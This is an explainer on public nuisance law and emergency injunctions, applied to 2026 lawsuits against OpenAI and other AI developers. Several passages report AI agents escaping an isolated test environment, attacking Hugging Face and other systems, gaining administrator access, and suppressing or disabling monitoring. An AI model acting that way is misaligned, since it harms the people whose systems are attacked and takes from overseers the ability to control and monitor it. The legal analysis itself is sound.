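# Public nuisance suits and emergency court orders against dangerous AI systems

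## What public nuisance, abatement and emergency injunctions are

Public nuisance is a doctrine of English and American law under which a court can stop conduct that harms the public at large, such as fouling a river or blocking a road. The court usually does this with an injunction, which orders a named party to do something or to stop doing something. A judge can punish disobedience as contempt of court. Judges issue some injunctions after a full trial and others within days of a complaint, before hearing much evidence, because the damage might be done by the time of a trial. In 2026 Florida, California and a group of nonprofits sued AI developers, raising the question of whether courts can use such powers to halt a dangerous AI system. The law involved is mainly American, and much of it is Californian because two of the suits are in the San Francisco Superior Court.

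### Public nuisance

Public nuisance began as a crime against the English crown. The first known statute on it, from the late fourteenth century, punished people who polluted waters and ditches near settlements, as the Supreme Court of California recounted in *People ex rel. Gallo v. Acuna* (1997). During the nineteenth century, attorneys general increasingly filed civil suits for injunctions instead of prosecuting. The doctrine's role later shrank, and the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, scholars and practitioners, left it out of its first summary of tort law in 1939. *Taming the Litigation Monster* (2022), published by the business lobby's Institute for Legal Reform, cites that omission as a sign of how small the doctrine's role had become.

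The Institute's second summary, the Restatement (Second) of Torts, brought public nuisance back. Section 821B defines it as "an unreasonable interference with a right common to the general public." A Restatement is not binding law, but judges often adopt its wording, and lawyers have built very large cases on this definition. The legal scholar Leslie Kendrick counts more than three thousand opioid suits that rely on public nuisance, and says such claims led to the $246 billion that tobacco companies agreed to pay the states. Kendrick also counts hundreds of other public nuisance suits, most of which failed.

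The phrase "a right common to the general public" excludes harms to individual rights, even when many people suffer them. The Restatement lists public health, safety, peace, comfort and convenience as common rights, and contrasts these with each individual's right not to be assaulted, defamed, defrauded or negligently injured. On that view, a firm that poisons a town's river interferes with a right the townspeople hold in common, while a thousand customers cheated by the same firm each have a private grievance.

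California codified its definition of nuisance in 1872. *Civil Code section 3479* covers anything that is injurious to health, is indecent or offensive to the senses, or obstructs the free use of property and so interferes with comfortable enjoyment of life or property. It also covers the unlawful blocking of waterways, parks and streets. Under *§ 3480* (2026), a nuisance is public if it affects "an entire community or neighborhood, or any considerable number of persons" at the same time. The Supreme Court of California held in *Gallo* that judges may not add to the statutory definition. They may, however, apply it to things that no legislature has singled out. According to Justia's summary of *People v. ConAgra Grocery Products Co* (2017), the court could find lead paint inside houses to be a public nuisance even though no law had declared it unlawful.

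The elements appear in the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 2020. Public Nuisance* (2025), a model instruction for juries. A private plaintiff must prove that:

1. the defendant, by acting or failing to act, created a harmful condition of a kind the code covers, or permitted it to exist;
2. the condition affected a substantial number of people at the same time;
3. it would reasonably annoy or disturb an ordinary person;
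4. the seriousness of the harm outweighs the social utility of the defendant's conduct;
5. the plaintiff did not consent;
6. the plaintiff suffered a different type of harm from the general public;
7. the defendant's conduct was a substantial factor in causing that harm.

The sixth element, special injury, applies to private plaintiffs but not to public prosecutors. The fourth is a balancing test, in which a defendant can cite the usefulness of its product. In *Gallo*, the court described the standard as objective, asking whether reasonable people looking at the whole situation impartially would consider the interference unreasonable.

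California cases differ on whether a nuisance requires harm that has already happened. The Judicial Council quotes a 1978 decision that calls damage or injury an essential element of nuisance. It also quotes a 1946 decision under which "mere apprehension of injury from a dangerous condition" can be enough, if it interferes with the comfortable enjoyment of property. Lawyers call a threatened nuisance an anticipatory nuisance, and many of the worst dangers people fear from AI would have to fit that category.

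Private nuisance is a related claim that protects land, whereas a public nuisance need not involve land. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 2021. Private Nuisance* (2025), the plaintiff must have owned, leased, occupied or controlled the affected property.

Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care, where that failure injures someone to whom the defendant owed a duty. A defendant can be liable for a nuisance without having been careless. But when a nuisance claim and a negligence claim rest on the same facts about lack of care, California courts treat the nuisance claim as a negligence claim, and the two succeed or fail together. This rule applies to a plaintiff who alleges only that an AI company tested its models carelessly.

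Product liability concerns goods that are defective or carry inadequate warnings. The leading California decision here, from 2006, came in a suit that local governments had brought some years earlier against lead manufacturers for product liability, negligence, fraud and nuisance. The California Court of Appeal let the nuisance claim go forward, but on a demanding theory. In the passage quoted by the law firm Jones Day (2018), the court based liability on the companies' promotion of lead paint for interiors while knowing the hazard it would create, conduct "far more egregious than simply producing a defective product." The governments therefore had to show that the manufacturers knew of the danger and promoted the dangerous use anyway, not just that they sold a dangerous product.

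### Abatement

Abatement is a court-ordered end to a nuisance. The defendant may have to stop the conduct, change it or pay to undo its effects. Damages are money for harm already suffered. *History of Public Nuisance*, by the defense lawyers' association IADC, explains that in England, courts of law awarded damages while separate courts of equity ordered abatement and injunctions. American judges now usually have both powers, but they still treat injunctions as discretionary, so they can refuse one even when the plaintiff has a valid legal claim.

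An abatement order can cost a defendant as much as damages. In the lead paint case, the trial court ordered three companies to pay $1.15 billion into a fund. The California Court of Appeal described the fund as money for abating the paint in ten cities and counties. Residents could not collect from it for past illness. The appeal court upheld the order in part but told the trial judge to recalculate the fund, because the evidence did not link the companies to paint in houses built after 1950.

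California Civil Code's *Section 3490-3496* (2009) allows any public body or officer with legal authority to abate a public nuisance. California Code of Civil Procedure's *Section 731-736* (2010) lets district attorneys, county counsel and city attorneys sue for abatement in the name of the people of the state. For an AI developer, abatement might mean withdrawing a model, or changing how staff test and monitor it while it stays in service.

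### Temporary restraining orders

The *Gallo* case shows the usual sequence. San Jose's city attorney asked for an injunction against 38 alleged members of a street gang that had taken over a four-block neighborhood, and supported the request with 48 sworn declarations. A judge issued a temporary restraining order (TRO) against all 38 without hearing from them, and ordered them to come to court and show why a longer order should not follow. Five appeared. The judge entered a preliminary injunction against the other 33 and left the TRO in force against the five until the court had heard their objections.

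A temporary restraining order (TRO) is a short emergency order that keeps the situation unchanged until a judge can hear both sides. The applicant must normally notify the other side or give sworn reasons for not doing so. According to *TROs*, a guide from the law library SacLaw, an applicant in California must show that irreparable harm or immediate danger will occur before a judge could hear an ordinary motion, which takes at least 16 court days. Irreparable harm is harm that money could not later make up for. The applicant must also show that it will probably win the case and that refusing the order would hurt it more than granting the order would hurt the defendant.

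A federal TRO lasts at most 14 days unless the judge extends it, according to the summary of Rule 65 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure in Florida Justice's *FRCP 65 Injunctions*. In California, a court that grants a TRO without notice holds a hearing on the preliminary injunction within 15 days, or 22 if the judge finds good cause, under the statute reproduced in LegalFix's *Section 527*. Because TROs are brief, federal appeals courts ordinarily do not hear appeals from them. A defendant who cannot wait can ask the same judge to dissolve the order or ask a higher court for an emergency writ.

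### Preliminary injunctions

A preliminary injunction lasts until the case is decided, which can take years. California Code of Civil Procedure *Section 527* (2011) bars judges from granting one without notice to the other side and requires the plaintiff to support the request with sworn evidence. Section 526 lists the grounds for granting one, including great or irreparable injury and money being an inadequate remedy.

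Federal courts apply the four factors in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc* (2008). The plaintiff must establish that:

- it is likely to succeed on the merits;
- it is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order;
- the balance of equities, meaning the hardship to each side, tips in its favor;
- an injunction is in the public interest.

In *Winter*, environmental groups wanted to restrict the Navy's use of sonar in training off southern California because the sonar might injure whales and dolphins. The lower courts had required only a "possibility" of irreparable harm where the plaintiffs had a strong case. The Supreme Court called that too lenient and required irreparable harm to be likely, which is hard to show for anyone suing over a small chance of catastrophe. But it decided the case on the other factors, holding that even if the sonar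 did injure the animals, the Navy's need for realistic training and the public's interest in that training plainly outweighed the injury.

California's state courts weigh two factors together: how likely the plaintiff is to win at trial, and how the harm to the plaintiff from refusing the order compares with the harm to the defendant from granting it. Public bodies can get an easier test, which comes from the Supreme Court of California's *IT Corp. v. County of Imperial* (1983), a dispute over a hazardous waste site. The county said the site's permit covered only geothermal and pesticide wastes, and its planning director found that about 66 percent of what arrived over two months was something else.

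Under the court's test, a public body must be suing over the violation of a law that specifically provides for injunctions, and must show a reasonable probability that it will win. The judge then presumes that the potential harm to the public outweighs the potential harm to the defendant. The court reasoned that a legislature that forbids an activity and provides for injunctions against it has already decided that the activity harms the public. The judge compares the actual harms to each side only if the defendant rebuts the presumption by showing that the order would cause it grave or irreparable harm. Lost revenue did not meet that standard in *IT Corp.*, where the company could go on processing the wastes its permit allowed. The law firm Severson reports a later decision that extends the presumption to orders requiring a defendant to act, though judges examine such orders more closely.

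The case still moved slowly under the easier test. Imperial County asked for its injunction in February 1981. The trial judge heard the motion on nine days between May and July and issued the order in August. When the state's highest court upheld the order in November 1983, the trial had not yet taken place.

Under Rule 65, a plaintiff seeking a TRO or preliminary injunction usually has to give security to cover the defendant's costs and damages if the order turns out to have been wrongful. California law also requires a bond for a preliminary injunction, but exempts the state and its local governments. This exemption could be decisive in a case against a large AI company, because the company's losses from even a month's halt might exceed any bond a nonprofit could post.

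Appeal courts can suspend a preliminary injunction while they review it. In *Winter*, the trial judge first banned the sonar from the exercises altogether. The Navy filed an emergency appeal, the Ninth Circuit stayed the ban, and the trial judge later replaced it with six narrower restrictions. In California, an appeal automatically suspends an injunction that orders someone to act, but an injunction that only forbids something stays in force unless a higher court suspends it through a writ of supersedeas or another stay. An appeal court can act quickly on a petition for such relief. When a company challenging a local ordinance was refused a preliminary injunction, the California Court of Appeal (1987) granted a temporary stay and expedited the appeal.

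### Permanent injunctions

A court can issue a permanent injunction at the end of the case, after the defendant has had full notice and a chance to present evidence. The plaintiff must have won, whereas for a preliminary injunction it had only to be likely to win. The plaintiff does not have to post a bond. The order has no fixed end, but a judge can change or lift it if the facts or the law change, and the defendant can appeal and seek a stay, as with a preliminary injunction. A court may still refuse the order to a plaintiff who wins. In *Winter*, the Supreme Court said that a permanent injunction on the same terms as the preliminary one would also be an abuse of discretion, even if the Navy had broken the law by failing to prepare an environmental impact statement. The plaintiffs' legal claim was to the statement, and a judge could order the Navy to prepare one without stopping the sonar.

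### The Unfair Competition Law

Both San Francisco suits also rely on California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL), which lets courts enjoin unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Because the law covers "unlawful" practices, plaintiffs can use it to enforce duties in other statutes. Under the UCL, courts can order a business to stop a practice and return money it took, but they cannot award damages. Public prosecutors can also collect civil penalties. Private plaintiffs must meet a separate test of standing, the stake in a dispute that a court requires before it will hear a case. They also do not get the presumption from *IT Corp.*, which the court framed for governmental entities.

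### The main positions on AI

California's own suit rests on the view that existing law suffices. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI's testing of powerful models without adequate safeguards is a present danger to the public, which a court can order the company to remedy. The nonprofits want a court to go further and freeze development. Their suit, Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX companies. It seeks to bar them from developing or deploying more capable systems, and to bar AI systems from researching such systems on their own, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026).

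In 2022, before any of these suits, the Institute for Legal Reform objected to the growth of public nuisance doctrine in general, arguing that the older limits on who could sue, and for what, had kept it contained. A separate objection is that judges should not decide questions that belong to legislatures. Faulk and Gray cite *Diamond v. General Motors*, in which a California appeal court in 1971 dismissed a nuisance suit over air pollution because controlling it was a question for state and federal legislatures. Someone who accepts that objection might still support an imminent-hazard statute, which lets an official, or sometimes a citizen, ask a court for a quick order against a serious danger before harm occurs. Under such a statute, the legislature decides in advance which dangers justify an order, and the judge decides whether one of them is present.

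## The argument that states can already abate unsafe AI development as a public nuisance

On November 16, 2026, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in the San Francisco Superior Court over the company's tests of its own unreleased models. Bonta's office calls this testing a public nuisance and wants a judge to order OpenAI to abate it. The case, *People v. OpenAI*, relies on the Unfair Competition Law (UCL) and the Civil Code's abatement provision, section 3494, rather than any new AI statute. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) quotes Bonta's summary of the theory: "Don't do things that can hurt people without proper safeguards in place."

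### From the Hugging Face attack to a lawsuit

Hugging Face runs an open-source platform where programmers share AI models and code. In July 2026 it was attacked by AI agents, which are systems that carry out whole tasks on a computer without a person directing each step. The agents ran on experimental OpenAI models, and OpenAI had meant to confine them to an isolated research environment. According to the California Attorney General, they reached the public internet and kept up the attack for roughly two and a half days. Headwaters Wire reports the state's figures that about 1,200 agents used a shared message board and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, taking roughly 17,600 hostile actions. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

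On July 21, OpenAI disclosed what it called an "unprecedented cyber incident", according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). The two sides therefore seem to agree that the attack happened, but they disagree about whether OpenAI was at fault and what a court should do now.

California alleges a wider pattern in which OpenAI's agents also broke into or attacked databases of code that many applications depend on, public information websites, and foreign government databases holding health records. It alleges that some agents attacked OpenAI's own infrastructure and gained administrator-level access to critical systems. OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. A loss-of-control incident is one in which an agent acts outside the limits its developer set without anyone directing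 it to. The figure helps the state show that the problem recurs, but it is weak evidence of how severe the incidents were, since an agent that briefly exceeded a limit inside the laboratory could count the same as one that attacked another company.

Bonta announced a formal investigation in August, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). On September 25 OpenAI announced a pause in training its most capable models. The state served its subpoena on September 30, and the pause ended the next day. The episode helps explain why the state would want a court order, since OpenAI could end a voluntary pause whenever it chose.

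Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation. The state says the company handed over some public information, "self-serving blog posts," and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*). California therefore pleads its facts "on information and belief," meaning it has reason to believe them but cannot yet vouch for them from personal knowledge.

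### Why California calls the attack foreseeable

Much of the public discussion treated the attack as a case of machines going rogue. Bonta's lawyers reject that description. They write of "science fiction fantasies of 'rogue' AI systems run amok" and call the attack "entirely foreseeable." Their argument runs as follows:

1. OpenAI knew that its models could find new weaknesses in computer networks and carry out attacks by themselves.
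2. It also knew that the models behave unpredictably and sometimes take destructive or deceptive steps to finish a task.
3. It puts safeguards on the models it releases, but deliberately leaves them out or removes them while training and experimenting.
4. It ran the experiments in an environment with exploitable flaws and without proper oversight.
5. In the weeks before the attack, it ignored or missed signs that agents had already got out and were misusing other people's computers.

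If a court accepts these points, the agents' independence does not help OpenAI much. In tort law, a third party's act can break the causal link between a defendant's conduct and an injury, but usually not if the defendant should have expected that act. An AI agent is also not a legal person, so a court has nobody else to hold responsible for what it did. OpenAI's position resembles that of someone who keeps a dangerous animal behind a weak fence and is liable for what it does after it escapes.

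The emphasis on knowledge also helps to keep the nuisance claim distinct from a negligence claim, and it follows the lead paint case, where the governments had to show that the manufacturers knew of the hazard. Bonta therefore alleges that OpenAI *knowingly* developed and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards. In a newsletter quoted by The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), he wrote that the company "disregarded red flags."

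Much of the evidence that OpenAI knew of the danger comes from OpenAI itself. The state says the company has warned of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. Boone reports that Attorney General Bonta also cites two of its recent disclosures. In October, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A month later, it published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they grow more capable. These publications are good evidence for the state because OpenAI can hardly call the danger unforeseeable after describing it in public. But using them against OpenAI may lead other developers to publish less, which would worsen the secrecy that is Bonta's other main complaint.

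### Fitting the facts to the elements of nuisance

The state has to prove six of the seven elements in the model jury instruction, all but special injury.

*A harmful condition.* The condition is the practice of testing dangerous models without adequate security and monitoring. The attack on Hugging Face is evidence that this practice leads to harm. Obstructing the free use of property looks like the best fit among the kinds of harm in the Civil Code's definition, because an agent that breaks into someone's server interferes with that person's use of it. The stolen or exposed health records are a weaker basis, since a breach of medical privacy does not by itself make anyone ill. It is unclear whether a court would read the nineteenth-century property phrase to cover networked computers, although *Gallo* leaves room for that reading.

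A public nuisance must affect a substantial number of people, but few organizations appear in the complaint as direct victims. Bonta's lawyers therefore argue that OpenAI's testing threatens any computer or network connected to the internet, and that governments, businesses and ordinary users must now pay to protect themselves. The California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) makes the same point about the cost of OpenAI's "unsafe experiments." The reasoning is close to that in a pollution case, where a factory saves money by leaving its neighbors to deal with the smoke. OpenAI could reply that each hacked company has only a private grievance, like customers cheated by the same firm. The state would have to answer that a reasonably secure internet is part of public safety, which everyone shares.

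*Annoyance or disturbance to an ordinary person.* The state quotes current and former OpenAI employees who see a "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term." At a press conference, Bonta said that agents could hack into the power grid, according to Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026). A case based only on these fears would be one of anticipatory nuisance, and California decisions conflict on whether fear of future harm is enough. The July attack strengthens the state's position because the state can ask the court to stop more of a harm that has already occurred, without having to prove that anything worse is coming.

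*Harm that outweighs social utility.* OpenAI's most natural defense is that its work is enormously useful. The state already concedes much of this, writing that AI could bring scientific breakthroughs, economic growth and better defenses against cyberattacks. But it argues that AI can deliver those benefits only if companies develop it safely. On that argument, a court would weigh the harm against the value of testing AI without adequate safeguards, rather than the value of AI as a whole. That comparison is much easier for the state, though testers sometimes remove a model's safeguards to find out what it can do, and that knowledge is useful for safety too. The state's better point is that a company that removes the safeguards has more reason to secure the place where it runs the tests.

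Neither Hugging Face nor the public consented to take part in an experiment. OpenAI had assured the public that the tests ran under strict control and constant oversight.

Causation requires that OpenAI's conduct was a substantial factor in the harm. This may be the easiest element to prove, because OpenAI built the models, chose the tests and ran the environment, and no customer or distributor came between its conduct and the harm.

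The last point separates *People v. OpenAI* from most modern nuisance suits against companies. Paint manufacturers had sold their product decades before the governments sued, and by then other people owned the painted buildings. OpenAI still controls the activity that California wants to stop. The models were not on sale, so a court could restrict testing without taking anything away from customers. This also weakens the objection that public nuisance should not apply to products at all, although Bonta has used the word himself, accusing OpenAI in a statement quoted by Bot Mutiny of having "knowingly tested a dangerous product."

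The UCL claim adds deception to the case. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its published policy for managing dangerous capabilities, calls for continuous and robust monitoring. Headwaters Wire reports that the state accuses the company of failing to set up such monitoring. Because the UCL covers fraudulent practices, California could win on this ground even if the judge rejected the nuisance theory. But the judge might only order OpenAI to stop making the misleading statement, without requiring any change to its testing. To change how the company tests its models, the state will probably have to show that the testing itself is unlawful, unfair or a nuisance.

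### The orders California wants

Headwaters Wire lists four forms of relief in the complaint:

- an injunction;
- abatement of the alleged public nuisance;
- disgorgement, meaning that OpenAI would give up profits from the practices at issue;
- civil penalties of $2,500 against each defendant for each violation.

The complaint names two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. Its title also includes "other equitable relief," which allows a judge to design further orders. Bonta is not seeking damages for Hugging Face or anyone else.

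The size of the penalties depends on what counts as a violation, which California judges decide case by case. If the court counted only 80 loss-of-control incidents, the two defendants would together owe $400,000. If it counted each person who saw a misleading statement about safety, and a million people had seen one, they would owe $5 billion. The lower figure would do very little to deter a company of OpenAI's size, so the injunction and the abatement order matter more.

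Judging by the allegations, those orders might require OpenAI to secure its testing environments, monitor agents continuously, keep some safeguards on during experiments, or report incidents to the state. OpenAI could still build more capable models, which the Irreplaceable Education Fund and other nonprofits want the same court to stop. A judge unwilling to halt AI development could therefore still grant California most of what its argument supports. It would then be difficult to decide whether a given testing environment was secure enough.

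Because the UCL provides for injunctions, California could also invoke the presumption from *IT Corp.* to seek a preliminary injunction on easier terms than a nonprofit could. As far as published filings and press reports show, it had not done so by early December 2026.

There are plausible reasons for waiting. A preliminary injunction requires sworn evidence, which the state says OpenAI is withholding. Boone quotes the state's complaint that the "risk of future harm is unknown" because of the company's lack of transparency. That statement supports a demand for documents, but it would be awkward to defend at an emergency hearing, where the state would have to persuade a judge that serious harm was coming soon. The judge might also ask why the matter had become urgent when the state had waited four months after the attack to sue.

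### Florida's suit over ChatGPT

Florida was the first state to sue OpenAI, on June 1, 2026, more than a month before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. Its case concerns ChatGPT as people use it. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) names five OpenAI entities and their chief executive, Sam Altman, whom the state wants to hold personally liable. Four of the ten counts fall under the Florida Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act, and the other six are negligence, gross negligence, defective design, failure to warn, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance.

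The harms Florida alleges are very different from California's. Florida alleges that ChatGPT has helped mass shooters, encouraged vulnerable people to kill themselves, and caused addiction and cognitive decline in teenagers. When he filed the suit, Florida Attorney General James Uthmeier said that OpenAI and Altman had "allowed a dangerous product to reach millions of Floridians."

Florida's nuisance count uses a loose definition, "any annoyance to the community or harm to public health," and identifies the common rights at stake as public health, safety and peace. For the wrongful conduct, it refers back to the other nine counts. The nuisance claim therefore mainly adds a remedy, and it will look weak if those counts fail. Florida also has to present alleged injuries to individual users in separate conversations as one injury to the public's health, a problem California largely avoids. ChatGPT's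 having millions of users in the state helps Florida's argument, but a large number of private injuries does not automatically amount to a public one.

The remedies in the complaint are hard to reconcile. Florida wants a judgment that the "marketing, promotion, sale, and distribution of ChatGPT in Florida" is a public nuisance. Taken literally, abating that nuisance would mean withdrawing ChatGPT from the state. Yet the specific injunctions Florida requests are much narrower. One would bar OpenAI from collecting data from children under 13 without notice and a parent's consent. Another would bar it from misrepresenting the risks of ChatGPT or failing to warn of them. A third would forbid, in general terms, any practices the court finds unlawful. Florida also argues that OpenAI could have used safer designs and still produced a chatbot, which suggests that it wants OpenAI to change ChatGPT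 rather than withdraw it.

Florida also seeks money, including punitive damages and penalties of up to $10,000 for each willful violation, and it demands a jury. In several counts it alleges that the injury will continue unless a court enjoins OpenAI "temporarily and permanently," but the list of requested orders at the end includes only permanent injunctions. Florida could have asked for a preliminary injunction on the day it sued if it regarded ChatGPT as an emergency.

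### The eight suits of October 2026

On October 14, 2026, eight more states sued OpenAI, each in its own courts: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. The states coordinated the suits, which share counsel and long identical passages (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). All the attorneys general except Arizona's are Republicans, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). Bonta is a Democrat, so attorneys general of both parties are willing to use existing law against OpenAI.

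These are mainly consumer protection cases, modeled on states' earlier suits against Meta over teenagers and social media. The states allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable and to simulate compassion, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and encouraged some users to hurt themselves or others. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) cites state consumer protection law as the legal basis and mentions no nuisance claim in any of the eight. The advantage for a state is that if it proves deception, it does not have to prove interference with a right common to the general public.

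The states want orders making OpenAI change how ChatGPT works and strengthen its protections for users, along with civil penalties and damages. Xinhua reports that some of the states also want limits on OpenAI's work on models that improve themselves, unless the company can show that such models are aligned with human values. Such an order would require OpenAI to prove safety before going ahead, and it goes further than any of the relief California seeks. It also fits oddly with the rest of the case, because a finding that a chatbot deceived teenagers is a much clearer reason to change the chatbot than to regulate research into its successors. The states have tried to connect the two by also accusing OpenAI of creating dangerous agents, the claim in the headline of the Associated Press' *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026).

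### OpenAI's response and the state of the cases

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said that California "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. He told the Associated Press that since the attack the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from its instructions or goals. He said the company would continue to share information with the Attorney General's office. In response to the October suits, OpenAI pointed to its parental controls, break reminders and protections for younger users, and asked for industry-wide policies.

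The complaint about being singled out has some merit. The nonprofits' suit names five developers and cites incidents involving more than one of them. Johnson reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has told Congress that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor models under test, or on written instructions to restrain them. If that is normal practice, OpenAI may have been no more careless than its competitors. This is a better argument about policy than about liability, because courts treat an industry's customs only as evidence of what is reasonable. A factory cannot defend its smoke by showing that a neighboring factory also pollutes. The steps OpenAI has taken since July may help it more. If it can show that its testing is now secure, a judge may see little left to enjoin.

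*People v. OpenAI* was 19 days old on December 5, 2026. A defendant in California normally has 30 days from service of the summons to respond, so OpenAI's response was not yet due. The October suits were less than two months old, and Florida's was six months old. As far as published filings and reports show, none of the ten states had moved for a temporary restraining order or a preliminary injunction, and no judge had ruled on whether OpenAI's conduct is a nuisance.

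Florida's suit also raises the question of which court should decide it. The state filed in the circuit court for Highlands County and wrote its complaint to keep the case there. A defendant can move a case to federal court if it raises a question of federal law, and Florida expressly disclaims any federal claim. Its fourth count makes the case harder to keep in state court, because it accuses OpenAI of unfair practices for violating the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, a federal statute. OpenAI can argue that a court must interpret federal law to decide that count. Florida maintains that it uses the federal act only to measure what is unfair under its own statute. Federal courts accept such cases only when the federal issue is genuinely disputed and substantial, among other conditions, which favors the state. The other common route into federal court is for suits between citizens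 of different states, and it is normally unavailable here because a state does not count as a citizen for that purpose.

The choice of court could affect the nuisance claim. Federal judges must apply existing Florida law and are often reluctant to extend a state's common law to something new. A Florida judge has more freedom to do so. If the state later sought a preliminary injunction, a federal judge would also apply the *Winter* test, which requires the state to show that irreparable harm is likely.

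## The argument that a court should freeze more capable models

On November 12, 2026, four days before California sued OpenAI, four nonprofits asked the same San Francisco court to stop five companies from building models more capable than their existing ones. The case is *Irreplaceable Education Fund et al. v. Anthropic et al.* The other plaintiffs are Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and Future Tech Insights, which operates as the Alliance for Secure AI. The defendants are Anthropic, Google, Meta, two OpenAI entities and two companies in SpaceX's AI business. Matthew Platkin, a former New Jersey attorney general, filed the complaint, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026).

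The nonprofits want two orders, which EconoTimes describes as follows:

- The companies may not develop or deploy AI systems more capable than their most capable systems on the filing date.
- They may not use AI systems to autonomously conduct or direct research and development of more capable systems.

The first order would limit what the companies can build, whether people or AI do the work. The second would let engineers continue their research but bar them from handing it over to AI. It is meant to prevent recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better successors, which do the same in turn, until people can no longer follow or steer the process. A judge who thought the first order too drastic could still grant the second.

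### From the companies' warnings to an unlawful practice

The nonprofits' argument has four steps:

1. The companies' own leaders say that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, possibly including human extinction.
2. AI agents have already broken into other people's systems against their developers' intentions.
3. Nobody has a reliable way to control these systems, and the danger grows as they become more capable.
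4. To keep building more capable systems under these conditions is therefore an unlawful and unfair business practice, which a court can enjoin.

For the first step, Irreplaceable Education Fund and the other plaintiffs quote the leaders of all five developers. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly" at about 25 percent. Elon Musk of SpaceX has spoken of "civilization destruction." A Google DeepMind paper said AI matching human intelligence in most domains could plausibly arrive by 2030 and could cause harms that "permanently destroy humanity."

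Some of these statements are better evidence than others. Sam Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence in February 2015, before OpenAI existed, so OpenAI can deny that he was speaking for the company. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg has acknowledged only "safety concerns" and the need to keep humanity in control. The most useful statement may be Anthropic's, which told prospective investors two days before the suit that a catastrophic AI incident could do more harm than the whole insurance industry could underwrite. Securities law punishes companies for misleading investors, which makes the statement more credible. But the law also encourages companies to list every danger they can think of, so a judge may read the statement as a legal precaution.

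The incidents in the second step begin with the July attack on Hugging Face. The nonprofits add an attempt to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library, unauthorized access to an Australian government healthcare database, a false report to the Philadelphia police, and an agent that got around a paywall to read Georgia's vote counts. The incidents vary widely in seriousness. All of them involve models from OpenAI or Anthropic, so Google, Meta and SpaceX can ask why a judge should restrain them for their competitors' failures. The nonprofits would answer that all five companies build the same kind of system and none has solved the problem of controlling it. They also cite reports that several frontier developers were investigating thousands of similar events.

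### How the Unfair Competition Law borrows other law

The last step depends on the UCL's ban on "unlawful" business practices. In *Cel-Tech* (1999), the Supreme Court of California said that the UCL "borrows" violations of other laws. A plaintiff can sue under the UCL over a business's violation of another law and seek an injunction, even if that other law gives private parties no right to sue. In a 1998 case, the same court let a private group use the UCL to sue a grocery chain for allegedly selling cigarettes to minors, a crime under the Penal Code. Voters have since tightened the rules on who may sue. To meet those rules, the nonprofits rely on the resources they say they diverted to deal with AI.

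The law they mainly borrow is public nuisance. ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026), an Associated Press report, gives the alleged violations as endangering public health and interfering with the use of property such as computer systems. Both track the Civil Code's definition of nuisance. Bot Mutiny lists five practices that the nonprofits call unlawful:

- letting AI systems improve themselves recursively;
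- building artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks, or anything beyond it;
- putting advanced systems into use when they could cause a catastrophe;
- putting systems into use that break into other people's computers;
- putting systems into use that could slip out of their makers' control.

Hacking is the easiest of these to connect to existing law. California's Penal Code punishes anyone who knowingly accesses a computer without permission, but a plaintiff would have to show that the company acted knowingly, not just that its software gained access. No California statute forbids a company from developing artificial general intelligence, so for that item the nonprofits need either nuisance law or the UCL's separate ban on "unfair" practices.

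Conduct can be "unfair" even if it breaks no other law, but California's appeal courts disagree about how to test for unfairness. Some weigh the harm to the victims against the usefulness of the practice. Others require the practice to offend a policy found in a constitution, statute or regulation. The weighing test suits the nonprofits far better, since few harms could be greater than extinction. Under *Cel-Tech*, plaintiffs also cannot use the UCL against conduct the legislature has clearly permitted. A statute that merely regulates AI development would probably not count as clear permission.

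Section 17203 of the UCL also lets a court enjoin anyone who "proposes to engage" in unfair competition, so the nonprofits can sue before a company has trained the model they fear. They still have to show that training it would be unlawful.

### Whether admitting a risk makes it unlawful to take it

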